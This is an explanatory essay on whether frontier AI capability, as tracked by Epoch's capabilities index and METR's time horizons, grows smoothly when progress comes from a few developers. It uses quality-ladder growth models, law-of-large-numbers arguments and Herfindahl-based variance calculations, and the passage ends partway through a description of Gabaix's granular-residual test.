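# Whether progress concentrated in a few frontier AI developers yields smooth aggregate capability growth

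## What is growing, and what would make its growth smooth?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. Each releases a better model every few months. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, the blogger thezvi had three recent releases to catch up on: OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google's Gemini Neon.

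Each release raises the best available AI capability in one step, and it then stays flat until the next release. Forecasters nonetheless fit a straight line to this record and use it to predict capability two years ahead. Economists similarly model a whole economy as having a nearly constant rate of technical progress, although nobody can predict when single inventions will arrive. An economy has thousands of firms, whose good and bad years can cancel out. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is less obvious that their combined progress will be smooth. Whether it is smooth also depends on what one counts as progress, since people use that word for at least three different quantities.

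### Maximum, average and sum

The *frontier* is the capability of the best model released by a given date, by any developer. It never falls, and it rises only when a new model beats every earlier one. The average over developers is the mean capability across each developer's best model. The total of research advances adds up every improvement in training methods, data or the use of hardware, including those that end up in models that are not the best. A *jump* is a discrete rise in capability that comes with a single release or innovation.

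Suppose three developers' best models score 150, 147 and 141 on some index. The third developer then releases a model that scores 146. Its best score rises five points and the average rises from 146 to 147.7, but the frontier stays at 150. Next, the second developer releases a model that scores 152. Its best score also rises five points and the average rises another 1.7, but this time the frontier rises two points. The research total rose in both cases, probably months before the release, when researchers found the improvements.

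The public record is best for frontier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates its main trend only from models that were state of the art on release. Nobody keeps a list of research advances, so their combined effect has to be inferred from capability and computing power. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind much of this work, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. That figure combines all software improvements into one rate, so it can't be used to tell whether they came from a few advances or many.

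### Smooth over what period?

Growth is smooth when its deviations from a trend are small compared with the growth over a stated period. The period is part of the definition, as an invented series shows. A frontier starts at 100 and gains 36 points in three years, one point a month on average. Eleven releases move it:

- In the first year, it gains 4 points in month 3, 2 in month 5, 4 in month 9 and 2 in month 12.
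- In the second, it gains 3 in month 14, 4 in month 18, 1 in month 20 and 5 in month 23.
- In the third, it gains 2 in month 26, 5 in month 29 and 4 in month 33.

Roughness is the average gap between actual growth and trend growth across equal-length windows of the series, divided by trend growth.

| Window | Trend growth | Actual growth, lowest to highest | Average gap | Gap as share of trend growth |
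|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1 | 0 to 5 | 1.4 | 139% |
| Quarter | 3 | 0 to 5 | 1.3 | 44% |
| Year | 12 | 11 to 13 | 0.7 | 6% |

The frontier does not advance in 25 of the 36 months. These flat periods and the jumps between them matter when forecasting next month's frontier, but someone planning a three-year budget can treat the same data as a line.

Smoothness and speed are separate properties. A frontier that gains two points every month grows smoothly and quickly, at 24 points a year, while one that gains three points a year, all in a single unpredictable month, is slow and jumpy. Growth can also accelerate and remain smooth if it is as even around the new, steeper trend as it was around the old one. In the first weeks, though, a large jump and the start of a steeper trend look alike. When Epoch AI simulated capability data in which the growth rate doubled, its method reliably detected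 the change within two to three months. Those simulations had one clean breakpoint, which real data may not have.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

All of this needs a number for capability. The usual raw material is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and every benchmark has a narrow useful range. Weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%, so a single test cannot follow progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula, which comes from the statistics of school examinations, where pupils may have sat different papers:

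$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores change around that point as capability increases. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs roughly 35 more ECI points to go from an expected 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

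Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores. The method does not use release dates, companies or computing power, so it does not assume that the resulting scores rise steadily over time. The fit gives a range of plausible values for each model, and the published ECI is the mean of that range. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

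Each ECI score has an uncertainty range, so a one-point jump may be noise. Epoch AI notes that new data can also shift old models' scores slightly, because every refit uses all the data at once. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to receive a score. The index could therefore miss the largest jumps for a while, because a model that scored above 90% on nearly every existing test would have no ECI until someone built harder ones.

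A developer can also improve greatly in one field while barely changing a single-number index of capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture capability, and say they chose it for simplicity. Their prediction errors have a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images.

### How METR's time horizon works

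METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times becomes the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
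3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success as a function of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI works. When models succeed, they usually finish much faster than people. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task.

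A time-horizon estimate is reliable only if the test suite has enough tasks of about that length. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few tasks at the longest lengths, a handful of successes can shift the estimate substantially, and the curve may show jumps that come from the test suite rather than from changes in capability.

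Smooth growth on tasks that can be checked automatically does not establish that growth is smooth on tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers public models and the skills that AI research needs. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review. Gains on automatically checked tasks continued exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

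### The scale changes the verdict

Take three models and one mathematics test, a mock version of the American AIME competition. In an early fit of the index by Epoch AI, the figures were:

| Model | Release | Mock AIME score | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 7% | 130.0 |
| o1 (medium setting) | December 2024 | 73% | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (medium setting) | August 2025 | 87% | 150.0 |

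The raw score rose by 66 percentage points in the first step and 14 in the second. On the index, the two steps are nearly even, at 10.8 and 9.2 points. The raw score exaggerates the first step because o1 arrived when this test was most sensitive.

Logarithms have a similar effect on the time horizon. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight, each step is larger in hours but the same size on a logarithmic scale. METR draws its trend as an exponential, which is a straight line on that scale, because it found that an exponential fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

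A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* found METR's reasoning a bit circular, because METR first assumes that the logarithm of task length is the natural measure of competence and then finds that competence grows in a straight line. The complaint is partly fair, since going from one hour to two need not be the same gain in competence as going from eight to sixteen. But a logarithmic axis does not make every series straight, and a horizon that gained one hour each year would flatten out on it.

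The ECI offers a partial check because it uses no information about task length. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When the index was new, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, by Epoch AI's estimate. Two quite different methods therefore produce roughly the same scale, on which progress looks even. This does not show that economic value, danger or anything else people care about also grows evenly on that scale, and Epoch AI warns against inferring that it does.

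Changing the scale can make the steps more even or less even in height, but it can't remove the flat stretches between them. A month without a new best model has zero growth whether capability is measured in percentages, points or logarithms.

How smooth growth looks also depends on which models are plotted. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which plotted some unreleased models alongside the public ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, a larger Anthropic model, with an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the same graph without trend lines, with public models only, and with one model family at a time. A jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier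 one also fit the points quite well. With so few points, it is hard to tell steps from a change in slope. The frontier as defined here also counts only released models, so its shape partly depends on when companies choose to release them.

### Chance, averages and effective numbers

Whether a staircase is surprisingly even depends on what chance alone would produce. The standard baseline is *Poisson arrivals*, which are events that occur at random with a constant average rate, independently of when the last one occurred. If frontier releases came this way, averaging four a year, 37% of quarters would have none and 26% would have two or more. About one year in eleven would have at most one release, and one in nine would have seven or more. The invented series above, with four, four and three releases in its three years, is more even than this baseline would usually produce. Poisson arrivals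 at the series' average rate would keep all three years to three or four releases only about one time in fifteen.

Such irregular events can still yield a steady total because of the *law of large numbers*, the result that the average of many independent random outcomes settles near its expected value. A single roll of a die lands within half a point of the expected 3.5 one time in three, while the average of a hundred rolls does so more than 99 times in a hundred. In growth theory, the innovations correspond to the rolls, and the averaging works as long as they are numerous, mostly independent and not too unequal.

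A plain headcount of unequal contributors overstates how much their ups and downs average out. The *Herfindahl index*, the sum of squared shares, corrects for this, and its inverse is the effective number of equal-sized contributors. If three developers account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of some total, the index is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$, and the effective number is $1/0.38$, or about 2.6. With shares of 90, 5 and 5 percent, the effective number drops to 1.2. The shares could be of research spending, computing power or past gains at the frontier, and each may give a different result. One developer may also run hundreds of research projects whose successes and failures are largely unrelated, in which case 2.6 effective companies could contain far more than 2.6 effective sources of progress.

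## How do growth models get steady growth from random innovations?

Since the late 1980s, many economic models of growth have used a *quality ladder*, on which each innovation improves a product by one step and displaces the previous leader, a process economists call creative destruction. With enough separate ladders, the economy as a whole can grow at a constant rate, even though growth on a single ladder is very uneven.

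### One ladder

*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1992) covers the single-ladder case, in which each innovation improves the same input. A monopolist sells the latest version of this input, which the whole economy uses. Other firms hire researchers to invent the next version, and whichever firm succeeds takes over the market until another does.

Each innovation multiplies productivity by a fixed factor $\gamma$. Innovations are Poisson arrivals at an average rate of $\mu$ a year, which depends on how many people work in research. As long as that number stays constant, output $y$ changes only when an innovation arrives. If $K$ innovations arrive in $T$ years,

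$$\log y(T) - \log y(0) = K \log \gamma$$

The number $K$ is random. For Poisson arrivals, its mean and its variance both equal $\mu T$. Multiplying a random number by $\log\gamma$ multiplies its mean by $\log\gamma$ and its variance by the square of that, so growth over $T$ years has

$$\text{mean} = \mu T \log\gamma, \qquad \text{variance} = \mu T (\log\gamma)^2$$

Suppose an innovation arrives every five years on average ($\mu = 0.2$) and raises productivity by 10% ($\gamma = 1.1$). Average growth is then $0.2 \times \log 1.1$, or about 1.9% a year, which is roughly the long-run rate in rich countries. But 82% of years have no growth, 16% have one jump, and 2% have two or more. About one decade in seven has no innovations, and about as many have at least four, which together raise productivity by 46% or more.

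The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far growth typically falls from its average:

| Period | Expected innovations | Average growth (log) | Standard deviation | As share of average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 224% |
| 10 years | 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 71% |
| 100 years | 20 | 1.91 | 0.43 | 22% |

The third and fourth columns both increase, but average growth increases faster, so a random staircase looks smoother from further away. The absolute gap from the trend still widens because output in this model is a *random walk with drift*, meaning that it rises at a constant average rate and nothing pulls it back to an earlier trend line. After a decade without innovations, expected growth over the next decade is still 0.19, so the lost growth is not made up. Anyone who extends a trend line drawn through such a series should expect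 the error to grow with the square root of the time.

The last column equals $1/\sqrt{\mu T}$, so it depends only on the expected number of innovations. Step size cancels out because larger steps raise average growth and its standard deviation in the same proportion. Step size matters if average growth is held fixed. An economy can average 1.9% growth a year with one 10% step every five years, on average, or one 1.9% step every year. The standard deviation of a year's growth is 4.3 percentage points with the 10% steps and 1.9 with the smaller ones. When steps differ in size, the mean depends on the average log step but the variance depends on the average *squared* log step, so rare large steps contribute disproportionately to the variance.

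Firms' expectations, as well as luck, can make growth uneven in the model. An innovator earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation. If firms expect heavy research after the coming innovation, they expect a short monopoly, so they do less research today. Aghion and Howitt concentrate on the case in which research employment is the same after every innovation, but they also show that it can alternate between high and low levels, which makes the arrival rate of innovations rise and fall.

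### Many ladders

In *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (1989; journal version 1991), Grossman and Helpman objected to an early version of Aghion and Howitt's model. In that version, one successful project improved every product in the economy at once, which made the innovator a monopolist in every industry. To avoid this, Aghion and Howitt had invoked antitrust law and required the monopolist to license its patents to many separate competitors.

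In Grossman and Helpman's alternative, every product has its own ladder, and research races run on all the ladders at the same time. The products form a *continuum*, with one for each point on the line from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many and no single one has any weight in the total. Consumers buy only the version of each product that offers the most quality for its price, and they spend the same amount on every product.

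The economy's growth is the growth of consumption adjusted for quality. Its logarithm is a constant plus the average, across all products, of the logarithm of quality. The growth rate then takes three steps to derive:

1. In a short time $dt$, each product has a probability $\mu\,dt$ of moving up its ladder.
2. By the law of large numbers, a fraction $\mu\,dt$ of all products moves up.
3. Each of these products gains $\log\gamma$ in log quality and the rest gain nothing, so the average rises by $\mu \log\gamma\,dt$.

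The growth rate is therefore

$$g = \mu \log\gamma$$

This is the same expression as Aghion and Howitt's average growth rate, but here the economy grows at exactly that rate every year. The randomness disappears in step 2, where a probability for one product becomes a share of all products. In the example, the whole economy had an 82% chance of stagnating in a given year. With a continuum of products, 82% of them stay where they are each year, 16% move up one step, 2% move up further, and the economy grows 1.9%.

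Individual products stay as unpredictable as before. After 50 years the average product has climbed ten steps, but a typical product is about three steps above or below that, and products keep overtaking one another.

A version with a finite number of products connects the two models. With $N$ products and equal spending on each, the variance of growth over $T$ years is

$$\frac{\mu T (\log\gamma)^2}{N}$$

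With one product ($N = 1$), output rises in random steps, as in Aghion and Howitt's model. As $N$ grows without limit, the standard deviation of a year's growth falls to zero. In the example, it is 4.3 percentage points with one product, 0.43 with a hundred and 0.04 with ten thousand.

Total growth is smooth because each innovation affects only a small part of the economy, so the races don't need to run at the same time. In an earlier model by Paul Segerstrom and colleagues, as Grossman and Helpman describe it, all researchers work on one product, then all move to the next, until every product has improved once. If concentrating researchers this way makes successes on the current product $N$ times as frequent, each success still affects only one $N$th of the economy, and the variance is the same as with simultaneous races.

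Equal spending matters for the same reason. Each product's share of spending stays the same however much it improves. If consumers instead shifted their money towards the products that happened to improve most, those products would gain weight and the average would depend on fewer products.

The arrival rate $\mu$ also has to be constant, and Grossman and Helpman derive it from the incentives to do research. A leader can charge up to $\gamma$ times its unit cost before buyers prefer the previous version, so it keeps a fraction $1 - 1/\gamma$ of its revenue as profit. Entrepreneurs enter research until its cost equals the expected value of taking over a market. Let $L$ be the number of workers, $a$ the labour that it takes to run research on one product at a rate of one expected success a year, and $\rho$ the rate at which consumers discount the future. Combining the entry condition with the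 limit on available labour gives

$$\mu = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)\frac{L}{a} - \frac{\rho}{\gamma}$$

With 10% steps, a discount rate of 5% and $L/a = 2.7$, the equation gives the arrival rate of 0.2 from the example, with about 7% of workers in research. Doubling the workforce raises the arrival rate to 0.45 and growth to 4.2% a year. The equation has no random term because no single success is large enough to change the economy's wages, spending or interest rate, so research effort stays constant from year to year.

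### Volatile firms in a steady economy

Real companies usually sell many products. Klette and Kortum (2002), in *Innovating Firms and Aggregate Innovation*, whose final version appeared in 2004, built a model in which a firm is the collection of products that it currently leads. They keep the continuum of products and add the following rules:

- A firm with $n$ products earns $n$ times the profit from one product.
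- It wins new products at a rate of $\lambda n$, by improving on products that other firms lead. A firm with twice as many products spends twice as much on research and innovates twice as often.
- It loses each of its products at a rate of $\mu$, when some other firm improves on it.
- A firm that loses its last product closes, and new firms enter with one product each.

When one firm wins a product, another loses it, so the loss rate $\mu$ equals the rate of innovation by existing firms, $\lambda$, plus the rate of innovation by entrants.

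Suppose $\mu$ is still 0.2, with existing firms contributing 0.15 and entrants 0.05. When a firm with one product next gains or loses a product, there is a 57% chance that it loses its only one and closes. About 17% of such firms close within a year and 72% within ten. A firm that starts with 100 products has about 95 on average a year later, with a standard deviation of about six. It is far steadier than the small firm, but it will eventually close too, because it also loses products faster than it gains them. The economy still grows 1.9% every year.

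Klette and Kortum also use the model to explain why real firms' research spending persists over time, and why research as a share of revenue is largely unrelated to a firm's size or growth.

The model averages innovations over products rather than firms, so having few firms is not enough to make growth uneven. If five firms each owned a fifth of the continuum of products, and innovations stayed independent and equally frequent, growth would remain at 1.9%. Growth becomes uneven if something affects all of a firm's products together, such as a bad strategy, the loss of key researchers or a decision to stop work. It also becomes uneven if one discovery improves a large share of the products at once, whoever owns them.

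### Is the averaging step legitimate?

Turning a probability into a share is routine when the number of products is large but finite. The step is much harder to justify for a continuum of products, and economists have argued about how to do it since Kenneth Judd raised the problem in 1985.

Suppose someone tosses a separate coin for every point between 0 and 1. The outcomes at neighbouring points are independent, so the points with heads can form a set too scattered to have a well-defined length. It is then meaningless to say that heads came up on exactly half of the line. According to *A law of large numbers for large economies* (Uhlig, 1996), Judd showed that on the usual probability space one cannot even assign a probability to the event that the length exists.

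The probability space can be extended so that the average exists and equals one half. But Uhlig proves that the law of large numbers can hold on every stretch of the line at once only if the outcomes aren't random. If heads made up exactly half of every stretch, however short, the outcome at almost every point would have to equal one half, which is impossible because a coin toss is either 0 or 1.

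Uhlig fixes the problem by redefining the average over a continuum as a limit of finite averages. He cuts the line into $n$ equal pieces, takes one product from each, and averages their outcomes. If the outcomes are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$, this average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. As the pieces get smaller, the expected squared gap between the average and the common mean goes to zero, which is called convergence in mean square. The proof only requires calculating variances, so it works for outcomes that are uncorrelated in pairs, with the same mean and bounded variance, even if they are not fully independent.

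The repair justifies the step that Grossman and Helpman need. If each product counts as 1 when it has moved up exactly two steps and 0 otherwise, averaging over all products in the same way gives the share that moved up two steps, and this share equals the probability that any one product did.

With this repair, we can no longer make claims about a particular outcome of all the tosses taken together. Hammond (2023), in *The Monte Carlo Integral of a Continuum of Independent Random Variables*, argues that the ordinary average of such an outcome almost surely does not exist, and proposes another kind of integral instead. Nabil Al-Najjar's *Aggregation and the Law of Large Numbers in Large Economies* (2004) starts from ever larger finite economies and builds a continuum-like limit in which the law of large numbers holds on every stretch.

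For a country with thousands of products, the finite formula already gives a variance close to zero, so none of this undermines the economics. Uhlig's paper ends by warning that people may behave differently in a continuum than in any finite economy, even when the averages agree. That warning matters more for small industries.

His example is an insurance scheme. Each member's income is random and private, but everyone knows the average income. Members announce their incomes, and those above the average compensate those below it. If the average of the announced incomes differs from the known average, every member pays a large penalty, which is discarded. In a finite group, one member's lie changes the announced average and triggers the penalty, so each member does best by being honest as long as the others are. In a continuum, a single lie has no effect on the average, so members can gain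 by lying and the scheme fails.

In quality-ladder models with a continuum of industries, no single entrepreneur affects the total, so each can take the economy's rate of innovation as given. OpenAI or Anthropic cannot do this, because its own research plans strongly affect the rate that everyone else faces.

### Do the assumptions fit frontier AI?

The three models differ in what they assume about products, independence and firms:

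| Model | Products | Independence of innovations | Size of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Howitt | One input that the whole economy uses | Over time | One monopolist at a time |
| Grossman and Helpman | A continuum, with equal spending on each | Over time and across products | Each leader is negligible |
| Klette and Kortum | A continuum | Over time and across products | Firms hold few or many products, but each is negligible |

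A frontier developer's main product is a line of general-purpose models. A better model usually writes better code, solves harder mathematics problems and answers questions more accurately from the day of its release. One success improving every product is therefore a fair first description of a new general-purpose model, though Grossman and Helpman thought it implausible for an economy. The description is imperfect because models from different developers have different strengths, as Claude's coding and image scores show. That suggests a few partly separate ladders, still far from a continuum.

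On this reading, the single-ladder formula applies. If the frontier advanced through equal-sized random (Poisson) jumps averaging four a year, the standard deviation of growth would be 50% of its average over one year and 29% over three years. Growth would be uneven from year to year, but the trend would be visible within a few years.

The many-ladder model can also describe a single AI model, however. Grossman and Helpman point out that their products can be inputs to one final good instead of consumer goods. The final good could be a frontier model, and the inputs could be the methods used to build it, such as ways of filtering data, designing networks or using chips efficiently. Suppose there were a hundred equally important methods, and each improved independently twice a year on average. The standard deviation of a year's growth would be only 7% of its average, even if a single developer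 did all the work. With one such method, it would be 71%.

This version depends on several conditions that the theory can't establish. There must be many methods of similar importance, and an advance in one must not depend on an advance in another. Grossman and Helpman's formula also gives each input a fixed weight in the final good. If one method, such as a new way of training models to reason, made several others more valuable, its discovery would change a large part of the total at once.

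Even perfectly smooth research would reach the public in jumps, one per release, but these jumps would follow a different pattern from those in Aghion and Howitt's model. Suppose a developer's research adds exactly one point of capability each month. A release after three months raises public capability by three points, and a release after five months raises it by five. Longer waits bring larger jumps, and each release returns the frontier to the same trend line. In Aghion and Howitt's model, the length of a wait does not predict the size of the next jump, and later jumps do not make up for a long wait. The release record can therefore help distinguish the two patterns, but only roughly, because developers also choose when to release.

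A single developer's frontier releases are probably also more regular than Poisson arrivals, which makes growth smoother. Training a frontier model takes months of planning and computing, so a developer that has just released one is unlikely to release a much better one the next week. It is more doubtful that releases are independent across developers, since developers buy similar chips and read the same published research.

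In Grossman and Helpman's basic continuum model, every innovation brings a new leader, because the current leader has less to gain from research than an outsider and so never does any. With 10% steps, an outsider who succeeds earns a profit of about 9.1% of spending on the product, while a leader who moves a second step ahead gains only another 8.3% of spending. Frontier AI developers, however, do try to replace their own best AI models. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 eight months after o1. Grossman and Helpman mention a variant in which past success lowers the leader's costs for further research, which may be closer to AI.

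In the basic model, outsiders can also build directly on the leader's latest product, however far behind they were, whereas in other models they must first catch up. Which assumption holds for AI affects how evenly matched developers remain, and so how many can advance the frontier at any time.

The assumption that each firm is negligible fits frontier AI worst. With three or four leading developers, one company's failed training run or decision to delay a model can change the industry's total progress for a year. Its rivals may respond by speeding up, or by holding back models because they face less competition, and growth models with a continuum of firms can't represent either response.

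Economists have begun to add AI to quality-ladder models, though mainly as a tool for research. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) let firms choose between combining similar ideas, which succeeds more often, and combining distant ones, which brings larger gains. AI performs a share of a continuum of research tasks. Unlike Grossman and Helpman's continuum, this one does not smooth the arrival of innovations, because the tasks are parts of a single research effort and are not individually random.

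Innovations in Bazzichi and colleagues' model still arrive as a Poisson process, unlike in models of AI research that treat progress as a smooth variable. But the growth results are for *expected* log growth. A single ladder and a continuum of ladders can have the same expected growth and very different variation around it, so these results do not directly show whether growth is smooth.

Their main finding is that as AI takes over more research tasks, firms may at first aim for more radical innovations. Past some point they turn to incremental ones, because faster innovation by rivals leaves less time to profit from a big success. If average growth stayed the same, the single-ladder formula would imply rougher growth in the first phase and smoother growth in the second. AI also raises the total rate of innovation in the model, and the standard deviation of growth as a share of its average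 is $1/\sqrt{\mu T}$. More frequent innovations would therefore make growth on even a single ladder smoother relative to its trend.

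## How many independent advances does averaging need?

When every jump is the same size, the unevenness of growth depends only on the expected number of jumps. Real advances range from small savings in computing time to methods that a whole industry adopts, so the calculation must also account for how much the jumps vary in size.

### A formula for the scatter

Suppose jumps are Poisson arrivals, and one expects $n$ of them over some period. Their sizes are independent, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Growth over the period then has

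$$\text{mean} = nm, \qquad \text{variance} = nm^2 + ns^2$$

The term $nm^2$ comes from not knowing how many jumps will arrive, and $ns^2$ from not knowing how large they will be. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative scatter of growth:

$$\text{scatter} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + c^2}{n}}, \qquad c = \frac{s}{m}$$

The ratio $c$ is the *coefficient of variation*. It is zero when all jumps are equal and rises as they become more unequal.

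| Expected jumps | Equal jumps ($c = 0$) | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38% | 53% | 85% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 4% | 7% |

If seven equal jumps arrive in an average year, about one year in three will have four or fewer, or ten or more. With a thousand a year, growth will rarely differ from its average by more than 6%.

Suppose nine advances in ten add 1 point each and the tenth adds 21, so that $c = 2$. The large advances then provide 70% of all growth, and 100 advances in this mix average out only as well as 20 equal ones. In general, the effective number of advances is $n/(1+c^2)$. This is the inverse Herfindahl index again, using each advance's share of total growth instead of each company's share.

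Halving the scatter takes four times as many advances, and advances that arrive together count as one. If every breakthrough immediately brought nine equally large follow-ups, a thousand advances would amount to a hundred independent events, and the scatter would be 10% instead of 3%. Regular timing reduces the scatter, because the 1 in the formula comes from the randomness of Poisson arrivals and disappears if advances arrive on a fixed schedule.

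### One company can be smooth

As in Klette and Kortum's model, having few companies does not by itself make growth uneven. Independent Poisson streams of advances merge into a single Poisson stream whose rate is the sum of theirs, so yearly progress has the same relative standard deviation, about 3%, whether one company averages a thousand equal advances a year or ten companies average a hundred each. If ten companies each average one large advance a year, the relative standard deviation is about 32%.

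Projects inside one company may not be independent. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, gives the example of Walmart. If Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, its growth does not become steadier the way the combined growth of independent shops would, because the new supermarkets are exposed to the same company-wide successes and mistakes.

Data on company growth suggest that volatility falls less with size than it would if companies consisted of equal, independent parts. In that case, a company 100 times as large as another would be one tenth as volatile. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024) found in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* that volatility among publicly traded US companies scales roughly as size to the power −0.2, so the larger company would be about 40% as volatile. These figures describe sales, and research may average out better or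 worse, but they are a reason not to treat a developer with a thousand projects as a thousand independent sources of progress.

### What concentration adds

An AI developer's projects share the same management, often the same main computing cluster, and a single decision about when to release the next model. A problem with any of these can hold back all the projects at once.

To include such shocks, let developer $i$ provide a share $w_i$ of expected growth. Each year, a company-wide shock raises or lowers its contribution by some percentage, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the shocks are independent across developers, the variance of total growth that they cause is

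$$\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 = \sigma^2 H$$

where $H$ is the Herfindahl index. The volatility is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{H}$. Adding the luck of individual advances gives

$$\text{scatter} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c^2}{n} + \sigma^2 H}$$

In the earlier example, three developers have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, so $H = 0.38$. If $\sigma$ is 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, company shocks alone cause a scatter of 18.5%. The total scatter is 18.8% with a thousand equal advances a year, and ten thousand would lower it only to 18.5%. In this example, company shocks become the larger source of scatter once there are more than about 30 equal advances a year.

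The shocks may also be correlated, for example because every developer depends on the same chip supplier. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two developers' shocks, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The volatility from company shocks becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)H}$$

Spreading progress over more developers reduces $H$ towards zero, but the volatility never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. With $\sigma$ at 30%, the results are:

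| Developers | $H$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.25$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 0.38 | 18% | 22% | 25% |
| Ten equal | 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 22% |
| A thousand equal | 0.001 | 1% | 15% | 21% |

If shocks to developers' progress are independent, moving from three developers to a thousand removes nearly all of the volatility in aggregate growth, but if the shocks have a correlation of 0.5, it removes only about a seventh. Concentration therefore matters most when the shocks are largely independent. If developers mostly speed up and slow down together, growth would be almost as uneven with many developers as with three.

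Averaging also depends on how long shocks last. If each year's shocks are independent of the previous year's, averaging over three years reduces the 18.5% for three uncorrelated developers to 10.7%. A shock that lasts all three years, such as the loss of a research team, does not average out over that period.

### Large firms in a large economy

Economists face a similar problem when they try to explain booms and recessions. The volatility of an economy's output is again $\sigma\sqrt{H}$, where $w_i$ is each firm's share of output and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a firm's growth rate. A million equal firms with independent shocks of 12% a year would make total output fluctuate by only 0.012% a year. Actual fluctuations are around 1%, so economists have usually looked for causes that affect all firms together, such as monetary policy or oil prices.

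Gabaix argues that firms are far too unequal for this averaging to work. He calls this the *granular* hypothesis because the economy has a few large firms, or "grains", whose individual shocks move the total. *A new approach to business fluctuations* (Delli Gatti, Di Guilmi and colleagues, 2003) had also traced such fluctuations to the unequal sizes of firms.

US firm sizes roughly follow *Zipf's law*, under which the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. The second-largest firm is then about half the size of the largest, the third about a third, and so on. This gives the rate at which volatility falls:

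1. Among $N$ firms, set the smallest firm's size to 1. The largest then has a size of about $N$.
2. Total output is about $N(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1N)$, which is roughly $N \ln N$.
3. The largest firm's share is therefore about $1/\ln N$.
4. The few largest firms make up most of the sum of squared shares, so $\sqrt{H}$ also falls in proportion to $1/\ln N$.

Increasing the number of firms from a thousand to a million reduces volatility by a factor of 32 if the firms are equal in size, but only by half if their sizes follow Zipf's law. In Gabaix's simulations of a million Zipf-distributed firms, the median $\sqrt{H}$ was 12%, compared with 0.1% for equal firms. Shocks therefore average out about as well across a million Zipf-distributed firms as across 70 equal ones, and shocks of 12% to each firm make total output fluctuate by 1.4%.

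Gabaix calculated a $\sqrt{H}$ of 5.3% for the US economy in 2008, using each firm's sales as a share of GDP. That gives a productivity volatility of 0.63%. He then multiplied this by 2.6, to account for changes in employment and investment that follow a productivity shock, and got a GDP volatility of 1.7%.

He also tested directly whether shocks to large firms explain GDP growth, using data from 1951 to 2008:

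1. For each year, he took the 100 largest US firms by the previous year's sales, leaving out oil, energy and finance.
2. He measured the growth of each firm's sales per employee and subtracted the average growth of the 100, or of those in the same industry.
3. He weighted each result by the firm's sales as a share of GDP and added them up. He called the total the *granular residual*.
4. He tested how well the residuals of the same year and the two years before explained growth in GDP per person.

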